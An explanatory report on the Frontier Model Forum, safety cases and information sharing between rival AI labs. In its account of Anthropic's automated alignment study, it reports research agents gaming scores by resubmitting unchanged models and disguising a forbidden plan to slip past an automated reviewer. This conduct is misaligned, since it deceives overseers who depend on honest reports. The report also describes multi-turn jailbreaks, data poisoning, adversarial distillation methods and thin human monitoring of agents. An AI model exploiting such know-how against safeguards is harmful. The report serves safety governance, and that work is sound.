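# The Frontier Model Forum and neutral brokers for safety review between rival AI labs

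## What rival labs could share and what they could review

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete, and each does its own safety work. Each lab tests what harm people could do with its models, builds safeguards against misuse and studies how to make the models behave as their developers intend. The leading labs also fund a joint non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

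Information sharing here means passing on facts about flaws, threats or capabilities, without obliging anyone to judge the sender's work. In a safety review, an outsider examines another lab's safety evidence or research and judges whether it is sound. Several proposals would place a neutral broker between rival labs to make such reviews possible. The material the broker would have to handle depends on what a lab's safety work consists of.

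### The safety work of a frontier lab

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of helping people with a basic technical background to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* says that evaluations "differ substantially in their methods, purpose, and terminology", so the same reassuring score may mean different things at different labs.

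Safeguards keep a model's dangerous abilities out of users' reach. Anthropic, for instance, launched Claude Fable 5 with safety classifiers, separate AI systems that run alongside the model and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. Testers measure how hard safeguards are to bypass by looking for jailbreaks, inputs that make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. The safety non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

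A safety framework is a lab's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it promises. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development. A Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision, so the whole process is internal to the company. Every member firm of the Forum has published a framework, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five large developers sometimes lacked numerical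 thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

A lab can follow its framework to the letter without explaining why the thresholds sit where they do. A safety case has to supply that explanation, and it does so for one system at a time. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. They divide it into four parts and sketch an example:

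- The scope describes the system and its use, here a model open to anyone with a free online account.
- The objective is a level of risk the developer must stay below. In the sketch, a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is unacceptable.
- The argument runs that the model could not cause such harm even if it attempted to, because it lacks each of a list of dangerous abilities.
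- The evidence includes evaluation reports with their scripts, the results of expert consultations and a report by external red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

The reader of a safety case assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Nuclear power and aviation have long used the method. Critics object that it can give false assurance because an adequate case is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well the method works, although most practitioners think it works. A definition from older safety engineering, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies to AI, requires a case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and a case can be compelling and comprehensible without being valid.

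### Alignment research by AI systems

Alignment research looks for ways to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Labs have begun to hand part of it to AI systems because they have more ideas than researchers to pursue them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers". The rest of AI development is speeding up, so safety research at human speed would fall behind. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite Anthropic's own figures, which show that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged as of November 2026 and led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

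One example of such research is Anthropic's August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten failures in small open models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (caving in to a user's stated belief). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent searched the literature, chose a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score from a separate evaluator.

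The score is the share of the safety gap that a method closes:

share closed = (score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. For each failure, the researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left any one benchmark unimproved.

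The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across the ten failures, according to Anthropic. The gains carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model than Opus 4.8, prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training.

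These are strong results on narrow tasks, but several need qualification. On deception, Anthropic compares 85% for the agents with 20% for the humans. The human figure averages six proposals that the humans could not revise after a trial. The agents' figure averages the final results of whole runs, each the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' method did 20% better than the best single human proposal, a much smaller lead.

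Anthropic also states in its summary that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) are more guarded in the appendix to a retitled version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which drops the word "Reliably" from its title. They report that scores on an instruction-following test fell after the fixes for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but the samples were so small that the test could miss any drop below roughly 11 to 13 points. Chance is unlikely to explain drops in all ten comparisons, even though they used the same questions and some of the same models.

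The agents also sometimes cheated. Monitoring found 39 cases in 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. The researchers excluded all 39, and none became a reported method. The agents, the reviewer that approved their code and the model that confirmed the cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so a blind spot in that model could have affected all three.

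In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this kind of worry into a general argument. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They expect errors in AI-made alignment research to be harder to find than human errors, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve, so the remaining errors tend to be ones those judges miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. And ten papers by copies of the same model may look like ten independent pieces of evidence when all ten rest on one mistaken assumption. Chen and colleagues reduced the danger by choosing tasks with fixed benchmarks, but no benchmark exists for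 the question a safety case has to answer, which is whether all the evidence together is enough.

People review little of what agents do inside the labs. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, infer that people review 0.0001% of all agent activity or less. That figure covers monitoring for harmful behaviour and doesn't measure how carefully researchers read the studies that result from the agents' work.

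Outside reviewers would bring different models and working assumptions, and they would not need the result to be favorable. They are only a partial remedy, since Bowkis and colleagues list biases shared by human reviewers as a source of error. A lab cannot simply leave the checking to more agents either. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that current research agents could not adequately locate reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task, and that people still played a pivotal role in coming up with research ideas.

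### Telling, testing and judging

In a hypothetical case, Lab A discovers that its model refuses a plain request to write malware but complies if the user spreads the request over eight harmless-looking messages. The attack is realistic. Business Standard's *Explained* describes Crescendo, a technique Microsoft identified that could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Lab A suspects that the model of its rival, Lab B, has the same weakness.

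To tell Lab B about an attack, Lab A only needs to send a short notice with a description, a sample conversation and a view of how serious it is. Lab A can do this without Lab B's cooperation, but Lab B doesn't have to act on the notice. Outsiders who report flaws already face this problem. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that labs listen to them but dispute the severity, set their own dates for a fix and don't guarantee that they will act.

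Lab A can also test Lab B's model, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with each other's models. The access it needs depends on what it is testing. The public version will show whether an attack works on the product as sold. To find out whether the model itself resists the attack or only the classifier around it blocks it, Lab A needs a version with the classifier switched off. To test a model before release, Lab A needs early access.

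Lab B might answer that its safety case already covers malware, because its classifier blocked 98 of 100 requests in internal tests, and that the model is therefore safe to release. To judge that argument, Lab A has to work out why the two results differ and which one matters for the release decision. Perhaps none of Lab B's 100 requests ran over several messages, or perhaps the same AI system wrote both the test requests and the classifier's training examples. Lab A would have to see the safety case, the unpublished test data, the records of failed runs and the grading rules, and it might have to repeat the test on an internal model. Even then, whether two failures in 100 are few enough is a matter of judgement, and the two labs may disagree in good faith.

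Outside reviewers can repeat only part of the study by Chen and colleagues. Its code and benchmarks are public and its small target models are open, so anyone with the computing power can rerun the experiments on those models. But the 65% result began from an early version of Opus 4.8 inside Anthropic, and a reviewer without that version has to take the figure on trust. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they would embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", which could allow them to check such results.

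Few labs would give a competitor so much. The files Lab A needs to judge the safety case could also reveal Lab B's research methods and release dates. These are competitively sensitive information, meaning facts whose exchange could weaken competition. Lab A would also gain if a harsh verdict delayed Lab B's model, and Lab B could dismiss the verdict for that reason.

### The neutral broker and the five questions

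A neutral broker is a third party that performs three tasks for two or more rival labs. It receives the material, so that Lab B does not have to give its files directly to Lab A. It sets the review terms, which are the written rules on scope, access, reviewers, confidentiality, reply and publication that all sides accept before a review starts. It also settles disputes, such as whether Lab B may withhold the records of failed runs or remove a paragraph from the final report. The broker need not examine the safety case itself and can appoint reviewers from the other lab or elsewhere. An office that only forwards notices between labs does only part of the first task and is not a broker in this sense.

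Five questions let readers compare arrangements: who receives the material, on what terms, who examines it, who settles disagreements, and who learns the result. The answers for the malware example follow.

| Question | Lab A tells Lab B | Lab A tests Lab B's model | Reviewers judge Lab B's safety case through a broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the material? | Lab B receives a notice | Lab A receives access to the model | The broker receives the safety case and its evidence |
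| On what terms? | Any confidentiality the labs have agreed | Whatever the two labs negotiate | Written review terms set by the broker |
| Who examines it? | Lab B, if it chooses | Lab A | Reviewers whom the broker appoints |
| Who decides disagreements? | Nobody; Lab B acts as it sees fit | Nobody above the two labs | The broker |
| Who learns the result? | Lab B, and Lab A if Lab B replies | Both labs, and the public if they publish | Whoever the review terms name |

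## The Frontier Model Forum: members, money and workstreams

The rival labs that a broker would serve already share an organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 26 July 2023. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the text of the joint announcement, lists three tasks for its first year: identifying best practices, advancing safety research, and setting up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about risks. The founders also promised a public library of tests and benchmarks. They wanted to make independent, standardised evaluations possible, but they did not propose that the Forum carry out evaluations itself or check what its members reported.

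The companies announced Chris Meserole as the Forum's executive director in October 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

### Members and outsiders

*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a US House subcommittee in June, lists the Forum's six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The membership appears not to have changed since. Later that year, executives from five of the six firms, all but Meta, endorsed a new scheme for rating jailbreaks in the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The lack of an endorsement from Meta doesn't indicate that it has left the Forum.

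According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant has to meet three conditions:

- It must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale.
- It must have a track record of safety. It has to acknowledge the risks publicly, publish guidelines for assessing and reducing them, and support outside research and evaluations. It also has to show that it reviews its models for safety throughout their life and that a review can delay or suspend a release.
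- It must take part in the Forum's activities and support its safety work financially for at least three years.

The condition on track record is the closest the Forum comes to judging a lab's safety work. It requires an applicant to prove only that it has a review process with the power to stop a release, not that any particular review reached the right answer. The conditions apply only at entry and include no later re-examination.

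The Forum has broadened its definition of a frontier model. In 2023 the founders used the term for models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, which, read literally, excluded everything on the market. The Forum's *Our mission* now includes any general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a developer several months behind the leaders can still qualify.

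Six of the twelve developers with published safety policies listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, are not in the Forum: xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. The absence of xAI and Nvidia matters most for a scheme of mutual review. Nvidia and SpaceX, xAI's parent company, have both signed the White House accord on AI safety. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists both among the companies at a meeting on implementing the accord, along with four of the Forum's six members.

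No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum either. Meserole's testimony mentions DeepSeek only as a company accused of adversarial distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one in violation of the provider's terms. He described the practice as a security threat, and the Forum published a brief on it in February 2026. A broker that served only the Forum's members would leave out some of the labs those members worry about most.

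### Governance and funding

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations and other business leagues. US law allows such groups to lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. Lobbying can be hard to distinguish from policy advice. Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures, then advised policymakers to strengthen the existing channels for sharing information instead of building new ones.

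He runs the Forum under an operating board made up entirely of representatives of the member firms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one from each firm: Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, Polina Zvyagina of Meta, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Sasha Baker of OpenAI. Judging by their titles, most work on policy or public affairs and none runs a safety research team.

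The founders planned for some outside influence. Their 2023 announcement promised an advisory board of people with diverse backgrounds and perspectives to help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. The Forum now mentions only its executive director and operating board when it describes its governance.

It is hard to establish how far the members can direct the staff. They oversee the whole organisation through the board, and the only limit in the Forum's public account of its governance is the ban on lobbying. That account doesn't cover whether the board approves reports before publication, or whether a representative steps aside when the work concerns their employer. A broker would need rules on both points before it could accept a rival lab's files.

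Fees from member firms fund the Frontier Model Forum. It reported operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025, or about $500,000 per member in 2025 if all six pay equally. Over the two years, programmes took between 55% and 61% of spending and administration between 35% and 42%. If the Forum spent all its 2025 revenue, at most about $1.8 million went to programmes. Neither the annual report nor the governance page gives the number of staff, but that sum would not pay for many specialists able to critically review a frontier lab's safety case in detail.

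### The AI Safety Fund

A larger sum has gone through the AI Safety Fund, which the founders set up in October 2023 to pay independent researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives its size as more than $10 million, while the annual report gives $12 million. The money came from the four founding companies, three foundations (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences) and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Amazon and Meta are not listed as donors.

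At first an outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, a committee of independent experts was to advise it. This arrangement put some distance between the companies and the people they paid to study their models. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over managing the fund.

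The fund has made two rounds of grants. Under Meridian, 12 recipients shared $4 million for work on biosafety tests, ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities, and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Under the Forum, 11 recipients shared more than $5.2 million in late 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than 100 proposals for that round and a "rigorous review process", but does not name the reviewers. The recipients included Apollo Research, for monitors that detect scheming from an agent's visible behaviour alone, and FAR.AI, for a study of how far safety measures lag behind attackers. Both groups do work that can embarrass a lab, so the Forum has not limited its grants to harmless subjects. But the Forum, which the labs control, now chooses which outsiders receive this money to examine the labs' products.

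Some of the grants have produced tools that a reviewer could use. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with text and images that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain it. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on the steps towards a bacterial weapon and, as of the annual report, was withholding them pending a review of whether publication would be dangerous.

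When the fund announced its first grants, it said it would support research only on deployed versions of models (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*). Researchers it funds on those terms can find flaws in models already released, but they cannot test a safety case's claim that an unreleased model is ready for the public.

### The five workstreams

The Forum's website lists five workstreams for its own technical work: AI-Bio, AI-Cyber, AI-Nuclear, AI Security and Frontier Frameworks.

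AI-Bio has the best-documented routine. Biosafety experts from inside and outside the member firms meet bi-monthly to discuss how someone might misuse a model to cause biological harm, how to test for the danger, when a model's abilities call for more protection and which safeguards to use. The meetings helped shape three briefs, including one from December 2024 that classifies biological safety tests by method and subject. Another, from May 2025, describes an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological abilities may require further assessment or stronger safeguards.

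The third brief, from March 2025, covers how much of its test results a lab should reveal. Publishing everything helps other researchers but may also give attackers useful details or draw attention to a promising line of attack. The Forum proposes separating information into three tiers, one for the public, one for trusted networks of experts and one that the lab keeps private. A lab following the brief might publish its overall conclusion, send the test questions to a few biosecurity specialists and keep the model's most dangerous answers to itself. The middle tier comes close to what a broker would need, since it lets outsiders see material that the public cannot. But the tiers only determine who may read the evidence, so a lab can follow them even if its evidence is weak.

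AI-Cyber covers both the harm people could do with a model's hacking abilities and how defenders could use them. In November 2024 it produced a brief for security professionals who want to use frontier AI in defence. Every member's safety framework treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes in its February 2026 report on these threats that it can be hard to set thresholds for them and to test whether a model has crossed one.

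The AI Security workstream aims to protect models, and the computers on which labs train and run them, from theft and tampering. Its first brief, from July 2024, gives a baseline account of how firms approached security at the time. A June 2026 security brief, which Meserole summarised for Congress, divides an AI agent into the model, the harness (the software built around the model), the environment in which the agent runs and the outside tools it can use. The model and harness fail in ways that are hard to predict, so the brief recommends containing the damage with fixed controls on the environment and tools. Meserole added that, in higher-risk uses, no single agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world.

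AI-Nuclear is the newest of the five workstreams and was not yet among those in the annual report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* include only one title on the subject, the January 2026 research update *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*.

The Frontier Frameworks workstream has published briefs on what a safety framework should contain and where to set thresholds, followed by longer reports on capability assessments, safeguards and third-party assessments. In his annual report letter, Meserole credits the Forum with a key role in pioneering these frameworks, but the Forum itself traces them to Anthropic, OpenAI and METR in late 2023, about a year before its first brief on their components. The Forum's role has been to compare individual labs' existing practices and turn them into shared guidance.

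None of the five covers alignment research as such, although the Forum published a brief in January 2026 on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is whether people can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading the reasoning it writes out.

### How the Forum rates a jailbreak

The Jailbreak Rating Framework shows how this guidance works in practice. It provides a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking abilities. Without such a scale, a company may spend its time on a minor flaw and leave a dangerous one open. Security experts from the member firms helped write the framework.

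An assessor gives the jailbreak four scores. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that each runs from zero to three:

- Capability gain measures what the attacker can do that existing tools would not allow. A zero means no improvement on those tools, and a three means that the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards.
- Capability scope measures how widely the jailbreak works. A zero means that it serves one specific action or target, and a three means that it works in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign.
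- Ease of deployment measures how readily an attacker can put the jailbreak to use.
- Ease of discovery measures how readily someone could find it.

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain has the most weight because it limits how far the other scores can move the result. A jailbreak that anyone could find and use matters little if it only produces an attack already for sale on the black market. Because the baseline rises as ordinary tools improve, a jailbreak that counts as a real gain in 2026 may score zero in 2028.

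Suppose Lab A applies this to the attack that spreads a malware request over eight harmless-looking messages. If Lab B's model writes malware as well as it would with no safeguards, the capability gain is three. The scope depends on whether the same trick also works for other requests, such as attacks on industrial equipment. Eight ordinary messages take little skill to send, so ease of deployment would probably be high. Lab A could send Lab B a rating on a scale that both helped design, which would make it harder for Lab B to dismiss the report as exaggerated.

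Lab B could still score the same attack lower. The Frontier Model Forum says it will test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it has opened version 1.0 of the scale to public comment until 21 December 2026. Until then, the Forum advises against relying on the ratings, according to Tom's Hardware. The announcement does not name anyone to decide between conflicting scores or set a deadline for fixing a jailbreak that both labs rate as critical.

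### Guidance and accountability

By the end of July 2026 the Forum had listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and one research update. None of the titles refers to a review of a particular member's model, safety case or framework. There is no public sign that a workstream has ever judged whether a member's safety evidence holds up, though experts may well discuss one another's results in closed meetings, and a firm may change its mind as a result. The workstreams produce common guidance, and each lab decides for itself how well it has followed it.

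The five questions therefore have only partial answers here. Specialists from the member firms, and outsiders in AI-Bio, receive whatever a firm chooses to share. The Forum has not published rules on what a firm must disclose to them, and it names nobody to settle disputes over a member's evidence. The public learns what the participants regard as good practice but not which members fall short of it.

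Critics would say this is to be expected of a body funded by its members. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports Bill Gates's view that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and similar criticism from Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive. Both were talking about the industry in general, but the Forum's structure gives the objection some force. A lab that received a harsh verdict from the staff would have a seat on the board that oversees them. It could also stop paying once its three years were up. For Amazon and Meta, that would be May 2027, counting from the month they joined. If members pay equal fees, losing one would cut the Forum's income by a sixth.

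One can reply that the Forum was never meant to police anyone. The founders said in 2023 that it would draw on its members' technical and operational expertise to benefit the whole field. The people who know most about the safeguards of frontier models work for the companies that build them. They may speak more openly about a failed test in a working group that has no power to punish their employer, and the March 2025 agreement to share information about threats depends on the same openness. This is a good defence of the briefs and the rating scale, but anyone who makes it must also accept the critics' main point, because a body designed to pool its members' knowledge cannot judge them independently. Three of the founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, seem to have reached a similar conclusion, since they reportedly plan to create a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

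## How the Forum's information-sharing agreement works

The members' agreement to share information took about a year to prepare. The Forum worked with the firms' technical experts and lawyers to decide what rivals could tell one another and to set up the necessary legal protections. Every member firm signed the agreement, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published on 28 March 2025.

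The Forum had already tried sharing less sensitive information. It arranged briefings on work its members were publishing anyway, such as Anthropic's descriptions of several jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on malicious use of its models, and it helped notify researchers at the other firms. These trials could show whether a warning reached the right person at a rival company, but not whether a company would pass on something it preferred to keep quiet.

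*The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's published copy of Meserole's (2026) testimony to Congress, calls the agreement a "voluntary information sharing side agreement", which suggests that it is separate from the terms of membership. The firms have not published the text, so outsiders know it only through the Forum's summaries.

### What the agreement covers

Anything a firm shares must fall into one of three categories. The Forum lists typical contents for each but gives no real cases, so the examples below are hypothetical.

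- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from. A lab might discover that a phrase hidden in a few hundred web pages makes any model trained on them drop its safeguards.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A lab could warn the others that a hacking group is trying to steal its model and send them the internet addresses the group uses.
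- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously. A lab might report that its newest model broke into a simulated company network without human help.

Sharing a warning about hackers does the sender little harm, because the hackers threaten everyone. A notice about a vulnerability may embarrass the sender if its own model has the flaw. The third category, information about a model's capabilities, is the most commercially sensitive, because telling rivals what an unreleased model can do also reveals something about the lab's next product.

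The Forum describes the agreement's scope as narrow and aimed at risks to national security and public safety. A jailbreak that only makes a model swear would presumably fall outside it. Most alignment research also fits poorly. For example, a new method for reducing sycophancy is not a flaw, a threat, or a dangerous capability.

### One notice from discovery to receipt

Suppose Lab A wants to use the agreement to warn Lab B about the jailbreak that spreads a malware request over eight harmless-looking messages. The Forum has described some of the steps this warning would go through.

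| Step | What the Forum has made public | What it has not made public |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A finds the attack and decides whether to share it | Sharing is voluntary | Who at Lab A decides, and how quickly |
| Lab A checks that the notice is in scope | It must fit one of the three categories | Who rules on a borderline case |
| Lab A prepares the notice | The system protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law | What Lab A has to leave out |
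| Lab A sends it | The exchange is secure and confidential, and only member firms take part | Whether the notice passes through the Forum's staff, whether all five other firms get it, and whether Lab A can stay anonymous |
| Lab B receives it | The Forum tries to connect the teams that build defences, and Lab B may use the notice only for approved purposes | Whether Lab B must confirm receipt |
| Lab B acts on it, or does not | Shared information has led to improvements, according to the Forum | Any deadline, duty to fix the flaw or duty to reply |

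The Forum has given the most detail about what recipients may do with a notice. Its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses. Lab B may use Lab A's notice to detect attackers, strengthen its safeguards, improve its monitoring, prepare for incidents, design evaluations and look for the same weakness in its own systems. It may also use the notice in safety research, in its internal safety policies and in training, for example by generating artificial conversations that teach its model to refuse the attack.

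All nine permitted uses must serve safety or security. Lab B's sales staff would break the rules if they quoted the notice to win over Lab A's customers. Training is harder to police, because the same artificial conversations might also make Lab B's model a better product. The Forum has not explained who checks that recipients comply, or what happens to a firm that does not.

Lab B may look for vulnerabilities in its own systems and use the notice to design tests, but none of the nine listed uses covers judging whether Lab A's safeguards are good enough.

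Under the agreement, other member firms receive the material, and the Forum's staff may see it too. Recipients must keep it confidential, and the terms limit what it can cover and how they can use it. The recipient examines the material, mainly to protect its own models. The Forum has named nobody to settle disagreements, such as whether a flaw is serious. The firms involved may learn what came of a notice, but the public gets only a general summary from the Forum.

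### The Forum's account of the first year

The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from 16 February 2026, is the first public account of how the agreement worked in practice. The Forum reported that it had put protocols and policies in place for all three categories and that its members had shared information under them. The material included security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The last item suggests that firms share some of their defences as well as information about attacks.

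The Forum also used the exchange to develop shared guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate work or an attack. For instance, a question about how a virus spreads between cells might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning a weapon. If several firms pool the difficult cases they have seen, each can decide which requests to allow with more evidence than its own users provide.

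The Forum's claims about results are harder to assess. In February it wrote that the information had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer, which could be true even if the efforts failed. In its May brief it went further and claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document describes a single improvement or gives the number of notices, so the firms could have exchanged two a year or two a day.

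The Future of Life Institute (2025), which compares AI companies on safety, found in November that "details on implementation and use are unclear". In its update three months later, the Forum confirmed that firms were using the agreement. It is still unknown how much they use it and whether all six contribute.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum wrote the May brief because people often confuse three ways of handling safety information. The brief compares them because a body designed for one may do another badly.

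| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Keeping authorities aware of what has happened | Containing the damage and repairing it |
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
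| Actors | Companies, researchers and governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and others affected |

One attack can involve all three. Lab A is sharing information when it warns Lab B about the eight-message jailbreak before anyone has exploited it. If a criminal later uses the jailbreak on Lab B's model to build malware that shuts down a hospital, Lab B responds by closing the criminal's accounts, blocking the attack and working with the hospital. Lab B may then have to report the incident to an authority.

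The Forum's agreement has no public reporting timetable comparable to the one in the EU's code of practice for AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the code's safety chapter must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved it, and a final report within 60 days after that. In slides with the same title as the brief, presented at a US government workshop two days later, the Frontier Model Forum said it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

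The Forum also argues for keeping information-sharing among firms separate from reporting to regulators, because firms would describe fewer near misses to their peers if doing so triggered a duty to report them. The argument is sound for small warning signs, which a regulator would probably never hear about otherwise. The separation also suits the firms, which would rather discuss their problems with one another than with a regulator. It protects the public only if reporting duties exist elsewhere and serious incidents reach an authority.

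The brief's table does not include safety review. All three mechanisms deal with a flaw, danger or event that somebody has already noticed. A reviewer of a safety case has to find what its authors missed, and none of the mechanisms assigns anyone to do that.

### The distillation case

The best-known use of the Forum for sharing information concerned adversarial distillation, a threat to the labs' business as well as to safety. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three rivals were exchanging information through the Forum to detect it. In the full text, which the Hindustan Times ran as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

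Labs also distil their own models, training a small "student" on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" to get a cheaper version. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several methods outsiders use to distil models without permission, most of which are designed to capture the model's reasoning. An attacker can ask for worked solutions to thousands of science problems and store each question with its reasoning and answer. An attacker can also ask the model to correct draft reasoning, or to grade an answer and explain every criterion it applied. The attacker then trains the student on the results.

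Each of these requests could come from an honest user, so a single lab may struggle to spot an attack. If Google notices hundreds of new accounts sending similar mathematics problems at the same hours, it can describe the pattern to Anthropic, which can search for it among its own users. Comparing observations may also reveal a campaign that looks like ordinary traffic at each lab.

Bloomberg did not report whether the firms used the 2025 agreement for this sharing or another arrangement through the Forum. The agreement would cover much of it, since its category of threats includes the identities and methods of people trying to gain unauthorised access. But the sharing was limited, and the firms were unsure what antitrust law allowed them to exchange. Meserole later told Congress that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

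The safety argument for this cooperation is that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. A student model that learns to write code from a frontier model can also learn to attack computers, but it may learn little of the frontier model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Meserole warned in his testimony that a rival state could use copied abilities to attack the United States, and that anyone could misuse a copied model once its makers released it openly.

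The commercial argument is that imitations can undercut the labs on price and draw away their customers. One of Bloomberg's sources said US officials put the cost to American labs at billions of dollars of profit a year. The line between acceptable and unacceptable distillation is also partly commercial. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described a form of distillation that people largely accept as long as the researchers are not building commercial competitors to the lab's models.

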